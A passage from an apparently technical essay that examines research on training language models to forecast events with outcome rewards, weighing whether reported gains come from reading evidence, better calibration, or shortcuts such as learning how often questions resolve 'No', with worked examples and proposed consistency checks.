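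The total is also smaller than the improvement of 0.105 in the main test. The trained model scored almost the same in the main test (0.626) and the reader swap (0.628), but the untrained model did worse in the main test, where it searched for itself (0.731), than in the reader swap, where it read its own saved articles (0.702). This may be because the main test gives an unusable answer the worst possible score of 2, while the reader swap counts it as equal probabilities for every outcome. If about 2.4% of the untrained model's answers in the main test were unusable, that would account for the difference, and a good part of the 0.105 improvement would come from learning to answer in the right format. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the untrained model's answers were unusable.

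*Forecast-Dojo* probably overstates how much articles would help on ordinary questions. Its news coverage filter and a check for leaked answers together removed 148 of the last 378 candidate test events. Ye and colleagues also favoured forecast dates when the market price had moved a lot or the press had published heavily.

### Learned answers or less overconfidence?

Without articles, the trained model scores 0.765, where lower is better. That improves on the untrained model's 0.801 but is hardly better than the 0.771 from giving every outcome the same probability. This pattern fits a model that used to be overconfident and has become more cautious. Training may also have taught it which outcomes usually happen, such as favourites winning or nothing changing, but if it had learned many answers this way, one would expect it to beat equal probabilities by more than 0.006.

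The comparison is fair. According to the paper's appendix, the forecasts without articles cover the same 797 pairs as the others, with four forecasts per pair. Unusable answers can't explain why the untrained model did worse, since counting them as equal probabilities would, if anything, have improved its average.

A small example shows how much overconfidence can hurt a forecast. Suppose an event has eight possible outcomes, a model's favourite is right 35% of the time, and the other seven are equally likely.

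| Probability given to the favourite | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.957 |
| 65% | 0.920 |
| 35% | 0.817 |
| 12.5% (equal probabilities) | 0.875 |

*The model divides the remaining probability equally among the other seven outcomes.*

At 70% confidence, the model scores worse than someone who knows nothing, even though it picks the right outcome nearly three times as often as chance. Lowering its confidence to 65%, without changing any of its choices, improves the score by 0.037, slightly more than the whole gain without articles.

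A moderately overconfident model with some real knowledge could also score close to 0.771, so that score doesn't prove that a model is guessing. *Forecast-Dojo* tested 12 untrained models on these same 797 pairs. Without tools, Kimi K2.5 had a Brier score of 0.773, almost exactly that of equal probabilities, but its top choice was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. GPT-OSS-120B was right 32.4% of the time, yet its Brier score was worse than that of equal probabilities, at 0.896. So the trained GLM-4.5-Air may know quite a lot about these events without articles, and may have learned some of it in training.

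Ye and colleagues publish only Brier scores for the reader swap, but accuracy figures would help explain the 0.035 gain. If both versions of the model pick the right outcome equally often without articles, the gain comes mainly from caution. If the trained version is right more often, it has learned something about which outcomes to expect. Splitting the Brier scores into reliability and discrimination would also reveal improvements that don't change which outcome the model considers most likely.

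The same doubt applies to the 0.025 gain that appears only with articles. The trained model gained 0.123 from reading the untrained model's articles, compared with 0.099 for the untrained model, 0.102 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.114 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training may have made the model better at judging what the articles implied. Or the untrained model may have become overconfident after reading a few suggestive headlines, in which case learning to make less confident forecasts would produce the same result.

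As with the earlier training results, it would be fairer to recalibrate the untrained model before comparing the two. The researchers had set aside 80 other events, with 344 pairs of event and date, to choose settings and the best stage of training. They could use the outcomes of these events to estimate how far to pull the untrained model's forecasts towards equal probabilities, separately for forecasts with and without articles, and then apply these corrections to the 797 test pairs. If the corrected model scored about 0.642 on its own articles, the trained model's apparent advantage in reading would be mostly calibration. If a large gap remained, it would be much better evidence that outcome training had taught the model to reason from the news.

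Some of the reporting gap can close without any training. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of forecasting from a fixed set of evidence. Usually, a model reads everything together and gives a forecast. In the paper's method, the model reads one item at a time and judges how strongly that item supports each outcome. A formula based on Bayes' rule then combines these judgements with a starting probability, counting several articles based on the same report as one. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration. Untrained models can evidently get more out of articles than they do by reading them all together, so a better score from the same articles needn't mean that a model has gained a new ability to understand them.

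### When news makes forecasts worse

Articles helped all four readers in *AlphaBet*, but earlier studies found that some models responded poorly to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models with the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus. They built 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened, without news, and another as of the day of the news item, with its headline. They then checked whether the model's forecast and the crowd's had each risen, fallen or stayed the same.

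When the six models (1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters) stated probabilities, their forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's in only 22–35% of cases. They were also further from the crowd's forecasts after the news than before it. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. Showing that model all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, lowered its accuracy to 44%. Telling the models the crowd's forecast brought no measurable improvement.

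The test was hard in ways that had little to do with reasoning. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift from 60% to 65%. In the main version, they saw a single headline, while the crowd had been following events since the question opened. The setup doesn't explain as easily why the models did worse with more news, which should have put them closer to the crowd's position. None of the models had been trained on forecasting outcomes, so the results show the kind of weakness such training might correct, but not whether it does.

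*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four larger models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten news extracts. Across all the questions, news raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 3 percentage points and lowered the other three models' by between 2 and 4. Some effects within subjects were much larger. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by four points, and many of the smaller differences within subjects could be chance.

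The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered "No", citing precedent and the difficulty of carrying out such a policy. After reading headlines that called an increase likely, it switched to "Yes" and was wrong. Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its correct answer to a wrong one.

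Outcome rewards could plausibly teach a model to avoid the first mistake, because forecasts that follow rumours will often score badly. If the model learned to tell a proposal from a decision, it would be reading evidence better. But a model that had only learned to discount dramatic headlines would also have got the tariff question right.

(The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The researchers may have sometimes treated confidence in "No" as a probability of "Yes".)

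By 2026, stronger models that could search for themselves benefited much more consistently. In *Forecast-Dojo*, research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 untrained models, with GPT-5.5's going from 0.698 to 0.564. With tools, the average score also improved over the life of an event, from 0.670 in the first third to 0.606 in the last, while without tools it stayed near 0.769. From one forecast date to the next, the score improved by 0.071 when the models had recorded the most new evidence and by only 0.007 when they had recorded the least. This is roughly consistent with forecasts that follow the news, though events with a lot of news may also be easier to predict as they near their end.

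Ye and colleagues also trained a model there without outcome rewards, by having Qwen3-30B imitate the complete research sessions of a model about eight times its size. Qwen3-30B's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and it made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4. A model can therefore learn to research more and forecast better by copying a stronger one, so when an outcome-trained model gets better at searching, that alone doesn't show that it needed the outcomes to do so.

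### The limit set by a supplied summary

A model that can't search has only the information it is given, so training can't reduce its information gap. Levy may have run into this limit in the thesis's main experiments, which rewarded models for matching Polymarket prices. For each of 512 markets, a separate search model wrote a summary of a few paragraphs. The forecasting models, with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, had quite different scores before training but about the same scores afterwards.

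| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained | −0.62 | |

*A logarithmic score against the market price; closer to zero is better.*

Levy infers that the summaries limited performance, since a larger model would otherwise have ended up ahead. For example, one market was on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary included the false claim that the question had already resolved "Yes", and a trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market's was 0.6%. More practice at turning summaries into probabilities would not reliably fix an error like that.

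Another possible reason the models levelled off is that they had little left to gain. Even a model that reproduced every market price exactly wouldn't score zero on this measure. For a market priced at 10%, the best possible score is −0.33, which is close to where the models stopped, so this explanation is plausible if many of the markets had similar prices. There were also only two runs for each size, and the largest model's results varied far more between runs than the averages differed between sizes.

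A second experiment gives some support to Levy's explanation. With longer summaries from two search models, the small trained models improved somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more. The short summaries had apparently limited Sonnet most because it was best able to use more information. Training a small model on short summaries can make it look as capable as a large one, partly because both have little information to use.

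## Whether the gain carries over to other kinds of question

If outcome training teaches a model to weigh evidence, the model should keep its advantage over the untrained version when the questions change, but it should lose much of that advantage if it has only learned patterns specific to one question set. New questions can differ from the training questions in several ways, and each kind of difference tests for a different shortcut the model may have learned.

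### Four ways a test can differ from training

Suppose a team trains a model on yes-or-no Polymarket questions from 2025. The team could test it on Polymarket questions from 2026, questions from another site, questions that ask for a name, or a set with a larger share of "Yes" answers.

| What changes | Shortcut this would expose | What could still help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Memorized outcomes | The dataset base rate and the question writers' habits |
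| Question source | Construction artifacts specific to the old source | The base rate, if the new source has a similar one |
| Answer format | Defaulting to "No" | Naming the obvious favourite, or stating low confidence |
| Share of "Yes" answers | The dataset base rate | Wording that separates likely events from unlikely ones |

Most studies use questions from different dates. This is the weakest of these tests because, as noted earlier, the question writers' habits usually carry over. So although OpenForecaster beat the original model in all four months of its main test, we can't tell from that what it had learned. Chandak and colleagues also found that every model's scores gradually fell from May to August 2025, as expected when events are further from the training data.

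Changing the source is a better test, though a model can pass it by learning only the base rate. In the question sets described earlier, 22% of one Polymarket sample and 20% of the yes-or-no questions in a Metaculus tournament resolved "Yes". A model that learned to answer 22% to every Polymarket question, regardless of its content, would score 0.1604 on the Metaculus questions if it did the same there. That is almost as good as the best constant forecast's 0.16 and far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Its gain would carry over to a new site with new question writers.

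A fall in the score can be just as misleading, because outcomes often have different base rates in a new source of questions (a prior shift), which lowers even a skilled forecaster's score.

### OpenForecaster on questions from elsewhere

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on three kinds of outside question. The first test used 86 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX about events in July and August 2025. The model had the highest accuracy by a large margin, ahead of much larger commercial models, and its Brier score was close to the best. It had been trained almost entirely on free-form questions from news articles, so the FutureX questions differed from most of its training in both source and format. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of its training questions. However, with only 86 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard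 error of about 5 points.

The second test used 449 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from May to November 2025. OpenForecaster-8B did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, both far larger, but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B, which it had beaten on the team's own free-form test. Some of OpenForecaster's advantage therefore seems specific to questions like those it trained on.

The training set included 2,000 Metaculus questions from 2024, so Metaculus wasn't an entirely new source either. The paper gives 50% accuracy as the naive baseline for this test, but that is too low if most of the answers were "No", as they usually are on Metaculus.

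In the third test, the researchers measured calibration on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning across academic subjects. Calibration improved on all three. These questions aren't about future events, so the model can't have improved by learning how often events happen or how journalists report them.

The model could have achieved this gain by becoming less confident in general. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time but claims to be 80% sure of every answer. Under the free-form scoring rule described earlier, it would average exactly 0. If it claimed to be 50% sure of everything instead, it would average 0.15, without knowing any more or being any better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Such caution is a different skill from weighing evidence about an event, but it is still useful, and Chandak and colleagues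 suggest using it to make models say "I do not know" when their confidence is low.

### Training on one format and testing on another

Chandak and colleagues ran the smaller experiment described earlier, which trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions from *Forbes* articles, as part of a comparison of answer formats. They trained a second copy of the model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold and a third on 10,000 of each kind. They tested all three on the free-form questions from *The Guardian* and on yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025.

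| Training questions | Score on free-form questions | Result on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Free-form only | 0.086 | No improvement |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

*Higher free-form scores are better.*

Neither training on yes-or-no questions nor training on free-form questions carried over well to the other format. On free-form questions, yes-or-no training produced about a seventh of the gain that free-form training did. This counts against the view that outcome rewards teach a general forecasting skill, since a forecaster who got better at judging what an article implies should do better in both formats.

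One explanation is that much of what the model learned was how confident to be in its own guesses. It needs this for free-form questions, but a yes-or-no question asks for the probability of an event, and the answer is usually "No". A model can learn to be less sure of its guesses without learning how often events happen. This would also explain why calibration improved on SimpleQA, where the model also gives its confidence in its own answer.

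However, the two sets of questions differed in topic and writer as well as format. The Manifold questions also covered the previous five years, so Qwen3's earlier training data may have included many of the outcomes, and training on those would have rewarded memory instead of forecasting. A cleaner experiment would use both kinds of question about the same *Forbes* events.

The final training run also suggests that the model could quickly learn what it needed for yes-or-no questions. Only 2,000 questions, about 4% of the training set, were of this kind. The researchers put them at the end, in separate batches, and found the separation crucial for good results on them. One of the few things a model could learn from 2,000 questions is how likely "Yes" is overall, though it might also have been learning to apply existing skills to an unfamiliar format.

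### The same recipe with a model that searches

Ye and colleagues rebuilt OpenForecaster's recipe to compare it with their own training method. They generated 52,183 new free-form questions from news articles and used them to train GLM-4.5-Air, which they also used for *AlphaBet*. They left out the yes-or-no questions that the original recipe included. They then gave the trained model search tools and tested it on Forecast-Dojo's Polymarket events and on 343 questions from FutureX.

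After training, the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, close to the score from assigning equal probabilities. On FutureX, it improved from 0.612 to 0.583. The 95% intervals before and after training overlap on both benchmarks, so neither change is certain. By contrast, the method that trained the model to search improved about four fifths as much on FutureX as on Forecast-Dojo.

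Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how the training recipe supplies evidence. During training, the model received up to five fixed passages and never had to search for more. In the test, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, so it had less information to forecast from.

The age of the evidence may also have mattered. Every training passage dated from more than 30 days before the question resolved, while half of the Forecast-Dojo forecasts came within about six days of the event's close. A model that had learned that month-old news is not very informative might give too little weight to news from the day before a forecast.

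The answer format is a third possible cause. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model named one outcome and gave its confidence, and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. The untrained model gave a separate probability for each outcome. If two of eight possible outcomes each have a 45% chance, a trained model that names one of them with 45% confidence leaves the other with only about 8%.

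| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| A separate probability for each outcome | 0.593 |
| 45% for one favourite, the rest divided equally | 0.754 |

Both forecasters know the same thing, but the second cannot report that the race has two favourites. Its penalty of 0.16 is nearly five times the drop of 0.034 on Forecast-Dojo. Most events won't be this extreme, and the penalty disappears when there are only two outcomes. Still, the trained model's accuracy on Forecast-Dojo rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%, even though its Brier score got worse. One would expect this if the answer format prevented the model from reporting some of what it had learned. On FutureX, where the model used that benchmark's own answer format, its Brier score improved.

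A change in format or tools can easily hide any transfer from free-form training, so this comparison doesn't show that there is none. To separate the causes, researchers could ask both versions of the model for a full set of probabilities from the same saved articles.

### What training on market prices taught

A developer working alone trained DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, on a wider range of questions and rewarded it according to how events turned out. During training, the model used a reconstruction of the internet as it stood on the forecast date. It could search news and old versions of Wikipedia pages, open archived copies of websites, look up financial data and run code.

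The test used 100 randomly chosen questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots. One was whether any AI model would score at least 40% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, before May 2026. Nearly all the training questions had resolved before the tournament's questions opened. The model's Brier score improved during training, and it overtook much larger commercial models.

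The last two versions did best. Their training questions were the most varied, including questions from earlier Metaculus tournaments and some about personal decisions, such as whether someone would regret a choice. The developer thinks that variety helped them generalize. But the tools had also improved by then. At the start, the model could only search Wikipedia, so some of the overall progress came from better access to information.

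A sample of 100 questions is small for this purpose. Scaling the interval that Turtel and colleagues reported for 3,300 questions gives about ±0.04 around a single score, though the error would be somewhat smaller when comparing two versions on the same questions. The later versions had also trained on Metaculus questions, so the test questions differed from their training data more in date than in source.

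One version also entered live Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. It was using ordinary web tools by then, which suggests that what it had learned was useful outside the reconstruction. But a small prize is weak evidence of how much the training contributed, because the untrained model might also have won something. A model trained with as few as three tool calls per question also did well with ten.

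Training on market prices worked less well. A model rewarded for matching the price of a heavily traded market improved quickly on questions of that kind, but the gain carried over poorly to others. The developer attributes this to the amount of commentary that popular markets attract. If several articles discuss the odds of a Federal Reserve rate cut, a model can earn its reward by finding one and copying the number, which doesn't help with a question nobody has written about.

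If that's right, the model learned a shortcut that relies on odds published in the news, and a test without articles would not reveal it. A model trained on real outcomes could learn the same shortcut, because published odds also predict outcomes, but training would also reward it somewhat for improving on those odds. This explanation is plausible but untested, and heavily traded questions also cover different topics and may have a different share of "Yes" answers. One could test the explanation by removing every article that mentions odds or predictions, training again, and checking whether the gain on obscure questions grows.

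### A bot that did better on numbers than on "Yes" or "No"

Another developer used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 344 forecasting questions. Forecast accuracy made up 60% of the reward, and a grade for the model's reasoning, meant to discourage memorization, made up the rest. The trained model then competed in a Metaculus tournament in October 2025, alongside a simpler bot that used the original o4-mini.

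| Questions | Number | Trained bot's average score | Ordinary o4-mini bot's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 9 | 14.59 | 9.25 |
| Yes or no | 26 | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| All | 35 | 3.23 | 4.16 |

*Higher is better, and 0 is the score for an uninformed guess.*

The trained bot did worse on yes-or-no questions, where it could default to "No", and better on questions without that shortcut. At first sight, this is the opposite of what one would expect if outcome rewards mainly taught the model to say "No". Lack of practice isn't an obvious explanation, since more than half of the training examples were yes-or-no questions.

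The bot's mistakes support the same conclusion. One question was whether Metaculus forecasters would raise their estimated probability of a change in American tax-credit rules above 5.7% within about two weeks. The trained bot found that several law firms had confirmed a relevant change in the law, and gave a probability of 74%. The ordinary bot gave 15% because it saw little reason for the estimate to move so soon, and the estimate did not rise above 5.7%. The trained bot had found good evidence about the law but misjudged whether other forecasters would notice it.

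The averages are weak evidence. The gap on yes-or-no questions adds up to about 81 points over 26 questions, and the developer's two examples alone were worth +77 and −62 points, so one or two different outcomes could have reversed it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of how each bot reached its final forecast. The trained bot had three teams of agents that revised their forecasts until they nearly agreed, whereas the ordinary one took the median of five forecasts.

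### Changing only the share of "Yes" answers

None of these tests isolates the last row of the first table, the share of "Yes" answers. Researchers could do that without writing any new questions, by giving more weight to the "Yes" questions in an existing test set. The Brier score for a share of b′ would be

b′ × (average score on "Yes" questions) + (1 − b′) × (average score on "No" questions)

If a team published just those two averages, anyone could calculate how its model would do at any share. This is a pure prior shift because the evidence for each answer stays the same.

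Repeating the calculation after applying the prior-shift correction described earlier is more informative. For example, three hypothetical models might be tested on a set where 20% of questions resolve "Yes". The untrained model can tell some likely events from unlikely ones, but its forecasts reflect a base rate of 50%. Training taught the second model only the true share. The third learned the share and also became better at reading the evidence.

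| Model | Skill at 20% "Yes" | Skill at 50% "Yes" | Skill at 80% "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.26 | 0.16 | −0.36 |
| Learned only the share | 0.14 | −0.11 | −1.60 |
| Learned the share and reads better | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.80 |
| Untrained, corrected | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Learned only the share, corrected | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Learned the share and reads better, corrected | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

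*Skill scores compare each model with the best constant forecast at that share. For the first group of likely events, the first two models flag half of the "Yes" questions and an eighth of the "No" questions; the third flags 70% and 10%.*

On the original set, both trained models score much better than the untrained one. Without the correction, both score very badly when the share is 80%, so a simple stress test would make the third model look like a failure. With the correction, the third model keeps its advantage at every share, while the second model's scores are identical to the untrained model's because training changed only its assumption about the share.

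To run this on real models, researchers would first need to estimate the share each model assumes. They could do so by using a separate set of questions to find the multiplier for the model's odds that gives the best Brier score. This is especially important for the untrained model, which may assume a share that doesn't match any dataset.

The reweighted scores become very noisy if few questions resolve "Yes". In Murphy's set of 200 market questions, 12% did, so raising their share to 50% would make 24 questions count for half of the score. The test also removes only the effect of the overall share of "Yes" answers. A model that had learned which phrasings tend to go with "Yes" would keep that advantage after the correction, and so would a model that was better at reading the articles. Repeating the test without articles would help to distinguish the two.

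Neither Chandak and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report this comparison for their models. The comparison would suit Forecast-Dojo less well than an ordinary set of yes-or-no questions, because only 40 of Forecast-Dojo's 230 test events have just two outcomes.

### Bots against people

Live tournaments avoid many of the problems with backtests because nobody knows the answers when the bots forecast. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of the best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season.

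| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The year before, the bots as a team had been far behind. In the summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

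Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot called Laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes a rival bot. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins, but this result and FutureEval together show that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on questions of this kind.

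These results are hard to explain if the best bots just answer "No". The professionals know how often such questions resolve "No", so a bot that knew nothing else would lose to them. In the spring scores, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This also hints that the bots were not just favoring "No", because a team that favored it too strongly would usually have many narrow wins when nothing happened and a few heavy losses when something did.

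The bots have also caught up on numerical questions, where they did worse than on yes-or-no questions in spring 2025. A year later, they beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, still their weakest format. There were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so this pattern may not last.

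However, the tournaments don't show what models learn from outcome training, because most strong bots don't seem to depend on it. An AI superforecaster is usually a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research. GreeneiBot2, the winning bot in spring 2026, gathers information from several news and search services, asks commercial models for forecasts and combines the results of several runs.

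Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview estimates that a good program of this kind is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize winners used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for other bots. Most winners also combined several forecasts, recalibrated them afterwards and kept them away from 0% and 100%. Because of that recalibration, a bot's forecasts can be at the right overall level even if the bot didn't learn that level from rewards.

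Some competitors do train on outcomes. Mantic, which helped to train GPT-OSS-120B in the work described earlier, came fourth among the bots in spring 2026. But its rank doesn't show how much of its performance came from training and how much from its search agents or the other models it may use. To find out, a team would have to enter the same bot twice, once with the trained model and once with the original, and recalibrate both on the same earlier questions. The live test by Lightning Rod Labs compared a trained model with the original, but didn't recalibrate them.

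The tournaments also cover a narrow range of questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how quickly the bots' success declines on less traditional questions. Its first example is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Outcome rewards are poorly suited to teaching models to answer such questions, because only one party wins and nobody observes what the market would have done if the other had.

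## Whether altered questions and reasoning traces can expose prior-matching

A tester can compare a model's conditional forecast with its other answers even if the condition never comes true. If a model forecasts a 20% chance of a stock market crash after a Democratic win and 10% after any other result, its overall forecast for a crash must be between 10% and 20% to be consistent.

A model may weigh the evidence or only match a prior, meaning that it forecasts from learned expectations about how such questions resolve. Outcomes can't settle which it is doing, but a tester might be able to tell by changing the question or the news slightly and checking whether the forecast changes as it should. This test doesn't require knowing the outcome.

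### Matched questions that differ in one fact

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset builders slightly edit some of their test examples, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. For instance, one example has a picture and a true sentence about it, which describes two chow dogs as face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. Almost all the wording stays the same, including any accidental clue to the answer, so a model that relies on such a clue will tend to give every version the same answer.

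A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right. On ten language datasets, leading models of the time did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%. Contrast sets don't require anyone to guess the shortcut first, unlike the HANS test, which targeted one suspected shortcut. But Gardner and colleagues stress that only failures are informative. Nobody can write every possible edit, so a model that passes might still fail on others.

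Answers to altered questions are harder to check in forecasting. Anyone can see whether an edited caption is true, but nobody knows whether Russia and Ukraine would have signed a ceasefire if the news had been different, so a tester can usually check only how a model's forecasts relate to each other.

Three hypothetical forecasters answer the ceasefire question. The first always says 10%. The second never reads the articles but has learned from the wording of many questions how often warring countries sign a ceasefire within a given time. The third reasons from the articles.

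| Version | Always 10% | Wording-matcher | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will they sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026? | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Will 1 March 2026 arrive without a signed ceasefire? | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Will they sign one before 1 March 2027? | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| The original question, but the articles now report that both governments have agreed terms and set a signing date in January | 10% | 5% | 70% |

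The constant forecaster fails the negation test, because its probabilities for a question and its negation add up to 20% instead of 100%. It passes the later-deadline test, because the event need only be at least as likely by the later date as by the earlier one.

The wording-matcher passes both the negation and deadline tests because it relies on frequencies, which are always consistent with each other. If 50 out of 1,000 stalled negotiations produce a ceasefire within three months, the other 950 don't, and at least 50 produce one within fifteen months. Only the test with changed articles shows that this forecaster doesn't use them. A cruder version, which had learned only that questions beginning "Will" usually resolve "No", would also fail the negation test.

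### Ten checks that need no outcomes

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this kind of comparison into ten automatic checks. Software writes logically related questions, and the model answers each one separately. A formula then gives the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event probability p and its negation probability n, the guaranteed profit is

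violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

The violation is zero when p and n add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% produce. A constant forecast of 10% gives −2 ln(0.3 + 0.3), or about 1.02, a hundred times the limit. But they point out that always forecasting 50% passes this check perfectly, though it requires no knowledge.

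They also compared violations with Brier scores across a range of models from 2024. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, models with larger negation violations tended to forecast worse (a correlation of 0.60). On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was −0.36, so models with larger violations were, if anything, more accurate.

A check on conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It requires that the chance of peace talks resuming, multiplied by the chance of a ceasefire if they do, equal the chance of both. A model that gives every question the same default answer, such as 10%, fails this check because 10% of 10% is 1%. Some of the correlation reflects better models being better at everything, and the researchers tested only a few models.

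Forecasts can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit together better. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks the system adjusted for, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

### Which way the contradictions lean

A guaranteed profit shows that a model's answers conflict, but not whether they are too high or too low. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured the direction. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios and asked about each one both ways, for example how likely someone is to pass an exam and how likely the same person is not to pass. In percentage points, their measure comes to

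skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the skew was zero, so the models weren't simply failing at subtraction.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, which seems to me the wrong name for it.

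The formula treats success and failure identically, so it detects a habit of giving high probabilities to whatever event the question names. An optimist who gives success 80% and failure 20%, when both are equally likely, has a skew of zero. The measure is still useful for forecasting, because a model that defaults to "No" will give low probabilities to both an event and its negation, and its skew will be negative.

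### A lean that can predate forecasting training

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, phrasing the questions in several ways. In the neutral version, a model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". In the others, it answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the first label applied.

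In English, GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times out of 3,394. When asked instead whether the first label applied, it answered "No" 2,145 times. All five models answered "No" more often than they had chosen the second label, by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that models lean towards "No" in English whatever it means, because most of them also seemed to say it more often when asked whether they *disagreed* with the first label. This part of the finding is doubtful. With that wording, "No" means that the first label is right, so GPT-4o would have said "No" 2,129 times if it had kept to its neutral judgements. It said "No" 1,476 times, which is more only than the 1,265 times it had chosen the second label. The other four models also said "No" less often than their neutral judgements implied. The results fit a tendency to reject the label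 offered at least as well as a bias towards the word "No". Either would affect forecasts, since an ordinary forecasting question names an event and "No" rejects it.

The direction of the preference also varies between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models simple questions such as whether somebody who will probably be at a party might be there. Most had a fixed preference, some for "Yes" and others for "No". The researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "Yes" was right and its accuracy on questions where "No" was right, so a model that always says "No" scores zero. Only nine models beat chance on this score.

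Even the ordinary training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant can change how strongly a model leans towards one answer. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after this training. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. A model that leans towards "No" after outcome training may therefore have leaned that way beforehand, and the only way to find out is to give the same test to the model as it was before outcome training.

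The control matters just as much when a model passes. GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.5-Air, which forecasting teams have trained on outcomes, had skews of +6.3 and +5.0. If training on questions that mostly resolve "No" lowered all their forecasts by about three points, the skew would nearly disappear. The models would look more coherent even though they had learned only the dataset's base rate.

### The same checks before and after outcome training

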